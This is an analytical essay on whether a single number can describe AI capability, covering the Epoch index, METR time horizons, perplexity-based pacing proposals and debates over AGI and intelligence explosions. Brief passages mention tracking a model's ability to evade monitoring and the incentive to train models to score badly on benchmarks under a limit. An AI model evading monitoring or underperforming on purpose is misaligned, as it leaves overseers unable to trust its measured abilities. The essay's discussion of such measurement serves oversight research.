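In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that models like DeepSeek-R1 reason well because they simulate a conversation between different points of view, and they cite Minsky as a forerunner. They compared two reasoning models with ordinary ones on 8,262 problems, using another language model to look for signs of conversation in the written reasoning. The reasoning models asked and answered their own questions and changed perspective far more often than the ordinary ones, even when their reasoning was equally long.

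The researchers also experimented on a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. They found a feature associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model played a number game. The game is to combine numbers like 25, 30, 3 and 4 to reach a target like 32, for example by (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%.

That is a large effect, but it may have little to do with conversation. When Kim and colleagues strengthened random conversational features instead, accuracy rose only about four points more than with random features of other kinds, so most of the benefit seems specific to surprise. The model also checked its results nearly six more times per problem, and producing "Oh!" may make it more likely to detect a mistake. However, Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis puts the share of the improvement due to checking and similar habits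 at only about a fifth.

A training experiment supports their view better. They first trained small models to imitate either dialogues or monologues that reached correct answers to the same problems, then rewarded the models for correct answers. After 40 steps of this second stage, a small Qwen model that had started with dialogues was right 38% of the time, compared with 28% for one that had started with monologues. For a small Llama model, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. Writing in the form of a conversation seems to help these models learn.

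This doesn't mean that the model contains several reasoners. A single author can write a dialogue, and one network with one set of numbers produces all the voices. Kim and colleagues tested their judge on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed, and it estimated the number of speakers quite accurately. The test shows that the judge can separate the voices of different people, but not that there are several speakers when one writer argues with itself. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the reasoning is a discussion within a group or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

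The models' behavior when they get stuck is a closer parallel to Minsky's agents than conversation is, since his agents don't converse. During training, one model began to write things like "Again no luck" and then suggest trying negative numbers. In Minsky's terms, a critic had detected a failure and a selector had switched to another method. But a single mechanism could also produce these different sentences.

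Kim and colleagues found that strengthening the surprise feature activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise. More varied text would probably have that effect whether or not separate mechanisms produced it. A better test would be to disable the features behind one voice, such as the one that checks the arithmetic, and see whether the others still work.

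## Can one number describe what an AI system can do?

A language model, like a pupil, can get a single overall score no matter how many mechanisms it has. Forecasters use such scores to estimate how fast AI is improving, and OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed using one to limit how powerful new models can be.

A single score is useful only if models that are better at one kind of task are also better at most others. Otherwise, their ranking would depend on the choice of tests.

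### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers usually measure AI models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Each benchmark can only distinguish between models within a limited range of ability. Two weak models may both score zero on research mathematics even if one is much better than the other, and two strong models may both get nearly full marks on an easy test of common sense.

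Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked different benchmarks through the models that had taken more than one of them. If one model takes an easy test and a medium one, and another takes the medium test and a hard one, you can compare the two models and also work out how much harder the hard test is. Their formula for the score you should expect is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

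Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

On the scale in that paper, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5, from 2025, has 2.65. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of about 33% for GPT-4o and 88% for GPT-5. With a slope of 1, it would predict about 44% and 66%, so the same gap in capability can produce a large gap in scores on one benchmark and a modest gap on another.

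Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairings of model and benchmark, but the method can still compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. If you added 10 to every capability and every difficulty, the predicted scores would stay the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model that scores 165 isn't 10% more capable than GPT-5, just as 22°C isn't 10% hotter than 20°C. But you can compare differences between scores, so going from 140 to 150 should be as impressive as going from 100 to 110.

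In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied with Fable, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Small differences on the index mean little. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.55 (range 152.30 to 163.09) and Opus 4.7 at 156.31 (range 153.46 to 163.87). The ranges overlap almost completely.

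The number also depends on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues think their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, without revealing anything new about the models.

### Measuring capability in hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to understand. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. They then fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

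chance of success = σ(β(log₂h − log₂t))

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon, and β is how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The paper estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

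Even within these tasks, the horizon doesn't show how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose two models both have a horizon of 27 hours, but β is 0.6 for the first and 1.2 for the second. The first succeeds 90% of the time on tasks that take people about two hours, and the second does so on tasks that take about seven and a half. The second is clearly better for reliable work. But on tasks that take people 216 hours, the first succeeds 14% of the time and the second only 3%.

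The exact horizons are also uncertain, because people differ a lot in how long they take to do the same task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-analysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Yet the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR overestimated every human time by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long but would still double at the same rate. The trend could still be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

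A model with a time horizon of 27 hours can't necessarily do half of all the jobs that take a person 27 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also gave models some tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so this weakness may be temporary.

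The index predicts the time horizon quite well. Ho and colleagues found that models' capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of their time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. This is the best argument for the index, because a score that only summarised its own benchmarks would not be expected to predict a different kind of measurement. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon.

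### Does the better model win every time?

If one number fully described what models can do, the more capable of two models should do better on every benchmark. In the formula, if model A has more capability than model B, then C − D is larger for A whatever the difficulty. Multiplying by a positive slope doesn't change the order, and σ always rises, so A's expected score is higher. Any other curve that always rises would give the same result as the logistic curve.

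A single clear reversal, with A well ahead on one test and B well ahead on another, would therefore refute the idea that there is only one dimension. But many apparent reversals could be luck. In Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), Fable 5 leads a software engineering benchmark but comes second to Gemini 3.5 Flash on a benchmark for agents, with 45.0% against 49.6%. The margins of error are 4.1 and 3.9 points. If these are 95% margins and the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √(4.1² + 3.9²), or about 5.7 points, which is more than the 4.6-point gap.

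*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning, with the standard setup. ARC Prize, which runs the test, gave GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, but Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Part of the apparent difference between the two models may come from how well the test setup suits each one.

Mowshowitz also notes that Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model that ranks below Fable 5.2 on most tests, has a small lead on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, where a judge assesses a finished piece of work. He prefers Opus for editing. The judge's taste could explain some of Opus's lead, but taste should probably matter to someone choosing a model for editing.

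The strongest evidence of a real reversal comes from patterns across several models. Ho and colleagues found that their formula overestimated Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which requires models to use images, Gemini models did better than the formula predicted and several Claude models did worse. Chance is unlikely to explain why one company's models do better than predicted on images and another's on code.

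One number isn't enough to describe what models can do, as Ho and colleagues say, but it is a good approximation. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation.

### How many dimensions are there?

Researchers have also tried to count the dimensions using factor analysis and similar methods. Early studies disagreed on the number. Ilić and Gignac examined 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor. Burnell and colleagues (2023) examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ruan and colleagues (2024) studied about 100 models and found that three components accounted for about 97% of the variation in benchmark scores.

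The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests that cover most human abilities, and AI may need a different set. For instance, an analysis of reading and mathematics tests can't reveal a separate ability to interpret pictures.

More recently, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the index. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of what remains. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave positive weight to every major benchmark, from graduate science questions to coding. This component looks much like the general factor in human scores.

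The second component had positive weights for tasks like operating a computer and running a simulated factory, and negative weights for understanding video and solving the hardest mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The component was barely larger than you would expect from random data, but it fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding and agents.

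These results are less reliable than the percentages suggest. Many models had not been run on many of the tests, so the analysis filled each gap using the scores of the five most similar models. That assumes models with similar scores on some tests will have similar scores on others, which is part of what the analysis is meant to check.

### Why scores rise together

Correlated scores don't prove a common cause, let alone a common mechanism, as Thomson's dice showed for people. An even simpler explanation for the correlation in AI models is that newer models are better at most things.

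Suppose two abilities have nothing to do with each other, but developers improve both by 10 points a year. Each model also differs from the trend by its own random amount, separately for each ability, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the models come out evenly over L years, the variance that the trend adds to each score is (10L)²/12, and the correlation between the two abilities is

r = (10L)²/12 ÷ ((10L)²/12 + 10²)

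This gives 0.68 for models released over five years and 0.08 for models released over a single year. The abilities are equally unrelated in both cases, and only the range of release dates differs.

The real correlations are similar to the higher figure. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and it was nearly as high for different kinds of benchmarks as for the same kind. But Epoch AI warns that these figures depend heavily on the models' release dates and training compute. Some of its data run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the same order. The agreement between the index and the time horizon is weaker evidence for the same reason, since both have risen steadily for years.

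Scale works much like release date. A company that spends ten times as much on training can make a model better at both French and chemistry, even if the model uses separate mechanisms for them. Shared data can have the same effect, because a large collection of web pages contains text about both subjects. Developers also often produce dozens of variants of one model, and these are likely to have similar strengths. Counting each variant as an independent case is a bit like studying human intelligence by testing 591 people from a few large families.

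Epoch AI's analysis describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve all of them because customers want them all. Similarly, a child whose parents can pay for lessons in mathematics, French and the piano may get better at all three.

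The benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is stronger evidence, though models might still apply much of what they learn to other work.

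Comparing models of the same age, size and family would help. As with people, improving one ability and seeing what happens to the rest would be even better. If training a model on code improved only its coding, the overall score would mostly measure how much work developers had done.

### Profiles and averages

An alternative is to publish a capability profile, a set of separate scores for different kinds of ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) divides cognitive ability into ten equally weighted domains based on a theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, visual processing, speed, and storing new long-term memories. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories.

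If you only saw the 57%, you might expect GPT-5 to be moderately good at everything. People often call this kind of unevenness "jagged".

Whether uneven scores affect the total depends on how you average them. Suppose one system scores 50 in all ten domains, and another scores 100 in five and 0 in the other five.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in all ten domains | 50 | 50 |
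| 100 in five, 0 in five | 50 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean adds the ten scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-5 had at least one zero, so its geometric mean would have been zero.

The arithmetic mean is reasonable if you can use the system for what it does well and ignore the rest. For example, a system used for translation doesn't need to be good at geometry. The geometric mean is better if a job needs all the abilities, as when an assistant has to read a request, remember it and act on it. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to scores near zero. If the uneven system improved from 0 to 1 in its five weak domains, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 10, although it would still be almost useless in those domains.

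No kind of average can show how a system scored in each domain. A system that scores 100 in five domains and 25 in the other five has a geometric mean of 50, and so does a system that scores 50 in all ten. Minsky's complaint about single numbers applies to both arithmetic and geometric means.

Each of the ten domain scores also combines different skills. A mathematics score covers algebra, geometry and probability, so two models with the same score may fail on different problems. One could split each domain further, but eventually the profile would be a list of every question and whether the model got it right. That list would be accurate but almost useless for predicting how the model would do on a new question.

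Researchers use the ADeLe scales, described in the *ADELE technical blog*, to rate how much reasoning, specialist knowledge and other abilities each question requires. They can then see how quickly a model's success rate falls as each demand increases. A model might cope with very hard reasoning but fail whenever a question needs obscure facts. This is more useful than a list of benchmark scores because you can rate a new task on the same scales and predict whether the model will manage it. The predictions will only be good if the scales include whatever makes the new task hard.

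Epoch AI has also moved partway towards profiles, and now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general index of 155 might have a mathematics index of 160, which means it is as good at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. Separate indices are useful because the same model can score differently on each.

### A speed limit based on one number

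The stakes are higher when a number is used to decide what companies may build. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI developers agree on limits based on perplexity, along with other measurements, and promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Suppose a model predicts a two-word text, giving the correct first word a probability of 1/2 and the correct second word 1/8. Its loss is the average of −ln(1/2) and −ln(1/8), which is about 1.39, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

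Pachocki's argument is almost the opposite of Minsky's. He writes that the many techniques for particular abilities, which modern AI might seem from a distance to consist of, mostly harness intelligence that comes from a much simpler process. That process is training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a huge amount of text. If he is right, the quality of the model's predictions should be a good guide to everything built on them. His view is also close to Solomonoff's idea that prediction is the basis of intelligence.

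But learning to predict text, called pretraining, is only the first stage of training. Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called perplexity an excellent research tool but said it doesn't depend at all on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

His examples appear in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article. GPT-4o and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, have almost the same pretraining loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3, a later reasoning model, has about the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137. A limit on loss could therefore stop GPT-4.5 and allow o3, which scores 12 points higher.

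Two single-number measures thus rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. Both can still be useful, since perplexity measures how well a model predicts and the index measures how well it does on tests after all its training. But it would be a mistake to treat both as measures of one thing called capability.

Putting a limit on the number also changes what it means, because companies then have a reason to manipulate it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". The model would be worse at predicting ordinary text, so it might stay within a limit on perplexity, but it would lose very little useful ability. They still think such a limit would be better than nothing and could be part of a good set of limits.

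Kaplan has a similar worry. He also worries that if companies could no longer improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that don't do what people intend. Besides pretraining loss, he wants developers to track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

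Switching to the Epoch index wouldn't remove the incentive problem. Epoch AI warns that developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes the models look more capable than they are. Under a limit, a developer would have the opposite incentive and could train a model to do badly on those benchmarks.

Even a measure of speed can be ambiguous. After METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Newsroom America reported that AI might be speeding up the company's progress by a factor of two. These claims differ because a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying chips. METR wrote that much of the confidential evidence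 it saw had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing several figures instead of one, covering how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Adding these together would be strange, because better oversight doesn't offset faster research in any fixed proportion.

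### When a single score is enough

A single score is most useful for tracking progress over several years. Models reach near-maximum scores on individual benchmarks too quickly for those to show long-term progress, and errors that affect all models equally don't change the trend in a single score. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as before.

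They also tested whether their method could warn people of a sudden acceleration. In simulations where the speed of progress doubled, it usually detected the change within two or three months. But in simulations where nothing changed, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. A government could reasonably respond to such an alarm by investigating, but not by shutting down a company's research.

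A high score can also help you draw up a shortlist of models, but it isn't enough to choose between them. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Fable 5.2 first on a rival index, with a score of 65, and Artificial Analysis (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 second. At the max setting, Fable took an average of 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task, more than any other model in the comparison. Fable at that setting would be a poor choice for handling a thousand routine customer emails.

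An employer who wants to know whether a model can replace an employee needs to try it on the actual work. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index. An employer can use the index to choose which model to try first, but no score on it means "good enough for this job".

A single score is most misleading when it is used for safety. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low score on the general index despite being very capable in its own field. If an overall score averaged ten domains equally, a model that scored 100 in one and 0 in the rest would score 10. A rule that exempted every model below 50 would exempt this one, even if its one strong domain were cyberattacks. A rule meant to prevent cyberattacks should therefore base its limit on tests of cyberattacks,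 even if most models that are good at them also have high overall scores.

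## What follows for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

Predictions about AI often rely on a single scale of intelligence that nobody has said how to measure. Machines are expected to advance along it to human level, called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and then to superintelligence, where they outperform people in virtually every domain. Someone who thinks "intelligence" is a suitcase word may doubt that this scale exists. Some critics go further and conclude that AGI can't happen or that "superintelligence" is meaningless.

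Minsky didn't conclude either of those things. He expected machines to surpass people.

### From one performance to general competence

Brooks objected that suitcase words cover both a machine's performance on a specific task and the broader competence of a person who can do the same task. If a woman looks at a photograph and says it shows a baby with a stuffed toy, you can assume she could also point to the baby, and that a collage of baby parts wouldn't fool her. The image-labelling programs of 2014 gave the same label, but they couldn't point to the baby and such a collage would fool them. Chess programs beat every human, but they couldn't explain why a type of move is good. Brooks called confusing performance with competence a category error about the "fungibility of capabilities", and compared it to seeing a more efficient car engine and expecting warp drives soon. *The Seven Deadly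 Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) lists both this confusion and suitcase words among the sins.

Minsky's point is about correlations between abilities. If two abilities have a correlation of 0.4 among people, someone who is two standard deviations above average at one will typically be 0.8 above average at the other, so you can infer something about a person's other abilities from one good performance. Chess programs improved for decades without getting better at anything else, so the correlation among them was close to zero. Language models are in between, since their benchmark scores tend to rise together. You can therefore infer more from one success by a language model than from one by a chess program, but you can't assume that its abilities are correlated in the same way as a person's.

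Brooks's examples are out of date, since language models now answer follow-up questions about a picture and explain chess moves. The error he described was to assume that abilities come as a package. Somebody who sees a model fail an easy puzzle and decides it must be useless at law makes the same assumption. Brooks thought that fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded", but his argument doesn't support that much confidence, because if one performance is weak evidence about a machine's other abilities, it can't show that they are far away.

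### Is "smarter than humans" meaningless?

In a 2017 essay, the technology writer Kevin Kelly called superhuman AI a myth. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. The New Atlantis praised him for exposing a "false reification", the belief that intelligence is one bounded thing.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but argues that this doesn't rule out a machine smarter than people. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing and several kinds of hitting, yet every professional is better at it than an ordinary person because the professional is better at each skill. Likewise, a machine that beat people at every mental skill would be smarter than people, whatever weight you gave each skill.

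The British statistician I. J. Good had already defined superhuman machines in this way. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, quotes his 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition requires neither a single scale nor a single mechanism. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good guessed that the first such machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" but declined to guess what principles later machines would use.

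Kelly is right that many comparisons have no answer. If a machine is better at proofs and a person is better at handling an awkward colleague, there may be no fact about which is smarter. Beating people at everything is also a demanding standard. If a machine has a 90% chance of being ahead on each ability, independently, the chance that it leads on all of ten abilities is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With fifty abilities, it is about 0.5%. Real abilities tend to improve together, which makes the odds better, but anyone can keep postponing the date when machines overtake us by adding more abilities to the list.

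The philosopher Susan Schneider calls a system "savant" AI if it is superhuman in some areas and far below people in others. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, she uses this category to criticise the assumption that AI will progress in a straight line from narrow systems to human-level ones and then to superintelligence. A savant system, such as one that specialises in cyberattacks, could be dangerous without meeting Good's definition.

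### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes his argument that human intelligence is highly specialised and that our sense of being general is an illusion. He gave chess as an example, saying "we suck" at it because we don't have enough memory to search through many possible moves.

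Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise somewhat, but argued that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess, science and the 747.

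LeCun and three co-authors answered him two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that with finite time, memory and attention, people can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems", and that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him easily.

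Hassabis's argument about computability is weak. A laptop with unlimited memory and time could also compute anything computable, and nobody thinks that makes it generally intelligent. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran argues that a universal machine can imitate any other, but usually much more slowly, and might be much less intelligent as a result.

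The argument about inventing chess is better. Goldfeder and colleagues think people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. But people can design aircraft, which evolution never selected them to do, so that range must be very wide. It may still be a tiny fraction of all possible problems, but most of those have no pattern to learn and nobody needs to solve them.

Much of this dispute is about the word "general". In an earlier talk reported by Columbia Engineering, LeCun said he hated the term AGI but thought machines could reach human-level intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues instead propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Once it had learned those tasks, such a system would come close to Good's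 ultraintelligent machine. LeCun can therefore deny that general intelligence exists and still aim for something most people would call AGI.

### Should one AI fold proteins and laundry?

LeCun and his co-authors disagree with many AGI companies about how to build such a system. They want specialised systems, with different AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry. If a system's energy and computation are fixed, adding tasks leaves less for each one. Training on several tasks at once can also cause "negative transfer", where learning one task makes the system worse at another. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded partly because its designers concentrated on that problem. Even mixture-of-experts models, which look general, specialise internally.

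Minsky would have liked much of this, including their remark that the brain is "a system of systems". But it isn't an argument against broad machines, because they also suggest combining specialists into larger systems. A system that sends protein problems to one specialist and laundry tasks to another can do both. Whether you count it as one AI or several depends on where you draw the boundary, as with Minsky's Builder and the agents that work for it.

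Specialist systems also have a drawback that isn't clear from the protein and laundry example. Many jobs need several kinds of knowledge at once. A doctor has to know medicine, follow what a frightened patient is trying to say and calculate the dose correctly. If a separate system did each part, the systems would need to share a lot of information, and some mistakes would happen when they passed it on.

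LeCun has a separate objection to language models, which produce text one piece at a time. If each step has an independent probability e of going wrong, the probability that n steps are all correct is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

A model that makes an error once in every thousand steps, on average, would get through 1,000 steps about 37% of the time, but through 10,000 steps only about once in 22,000 attempts. This calculation assumes that the model can't repair its errors. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back, and the best models now finish many of METR's day-long tasks, so the calculation is a poor guide to them.

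Hassabis was also doubtful about current models. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January both men said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis thought today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI. According to The Decoder, he said at Google's developer conference later that year that AGI was possible within five years.

### Has AI already reached human-level intelligence?

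Four researchers at the University of California San Diego think AGI has already arrived. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. They don't require a machine to be perfect or to think like a human, nor do they require it to do everything, since no individual person can.

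Johnson describes their three tiers of evidence in an article for the university. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. They concluded that the best language models had passed the first two tiers, and that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

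Minsky's view applies to that last step. We credit a stranger with general intelligence after a short conversation because we know a lot about people, including that someone who talks sensibly can usually also plan a journey and remember what happened yesterday. With a machine, we have to test each ability that we would take for granted in a person, such as storing new long-term memories, on which GPT-5 scored zero. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a similar objection on Daily Nous, using the example of a look-up table like Ned Block's to argue that it isn't bias to consider where an answer came from.

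This objection means more evidence is needed, but enough tests could still meet it. Chen and colleagues rely on results from many fields, so they aren't making Brooks's mistake of inferring everything from one success. They also don't need intelligence to be a single faculty, because their definition is about which tasks a system can do and would work equally well if both people and machines used hundreds of mechanisms. They could therefore have answered the view that general intelligence doesn't exist even in humans. Instead, they call it "coherent and philosophically interesting" and set it aside as too disconnected from most discussion of AI.

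Their definition has a different problem. It refers to tasks that people can do, but they tell critics who say some of those tasks require a body that this demand is biased towards humans. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, points out that their own definition made human abilities the standard. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment slips from general intelligence to AGI, and considers the question of whether a model is AGI a bigger problem than the answer. Two people who agree about everything a model can and can't do may have nothing left to discover by arguing over that question.

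### Does "no single faculty" mean "no AGI"?

If general intelligence means breadth of ability, Minsky's view doesn't rule it out in machines. If he is right that the human mind has no single faculty of intelligence, then people mend taps, read contracts and calm frightened children without one, and a machine might achieve similar breadth without one too. A sceptic could reply, like LeCun, that people aren't truly general, but a machine with human breadth would be enough for most of what people hope or fear from AGI.

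The inference is also invalid if general intelligence means one common cause of many abilities, because a machine could have such a cause even if the brain doesn't. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is a theoretical example. None of the definitions of AGI that Goldfeder and colleagues collected requires a common cause, since they all describe what a system can do or learn.

Whether these abilities share a common cause matters a lot for forecasts, though. In Epoch AI's "deep" world, where one ability drives the rest, AGI could arrive quite suddenly. If the abilities are separate, they will probably reach human level one at a time, and the last could take many years longer than the first. Minsky's diversity claim is therefore better evidence about how AGI would arrive than about whether it will.

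Under Minsky's view, a machine could still get an overall score above any threshold you choose. But the date it passed that threshold could shift by years depending on which tests were used or how the results were averaged. A government that wrote "AGI" into a law, or a company that wrote it into a contract, would need to specify the tests.

### Does self-improvement need one quantity?

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

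The economist Robin Hanson mocked this idea in *The Betterness Explosion* (2011). Suppose somebody discovered a theory of "betterness". She could use it to make herself better at everything, including improving the theory, and might soon rule the world. Nobody worries about this, because "betterness" is a word for whatever we want more of and probably doesn't correspond to anything we could discover. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is much the same. An intelligent thing has many useful capabilities, and making it broadly smarter means improving a wide range of them, which is usually slow. He allows an exception for removing a handicap, such as taking someone off a drug that has left them barely able to think, which will improve many abilities at once.

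This applies the suitcase argument to self-improvement, but its target is fairly narrow. Hanson doubted that there would be a "local" explosion, in which a small team with one AI system makes a big innovation and quickly outgrows everyone else (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). Hanson wasn't denying that the world might become far more capable, or that progress might speed up.

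Large language models are partly evidence against Hanson's view. Developers found that training models on more text with more computing power improved translation, chemistry and coding together, without needing a theory of intelligence. But the improvement took years and enormous amounts of money, and several companies achieved it at about the same time. This is much closer to what Hanson expected than to one machine rapidly improving within a few weeks.

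Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who debated Hanson on this subject for years, thinks "intelligence" means something more definite than betterness. He defines it as the ability to reach goals efficiently across many different domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can study both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. This definition doesn't require a single mechanism either, though Yudkowsky thinks some improvements to a mind help almost everywhere. The post *New report* (2013), which announced his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, cites as evidence that our ancestors' brains kept growing over evolutionary time. He infers that extra brain tissue was bringing increasing benefits, presumably because the wiring had improved.

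The evidence is suggestive, but it concerns survival and reproduction rather than problem-solving. Culture could also explain much of what people can do. A modern engineer's brain is probably about as good as a prehistoric hunter's, but only the engineer can design a bridge, because the engineer learned from thousands of earlier people.

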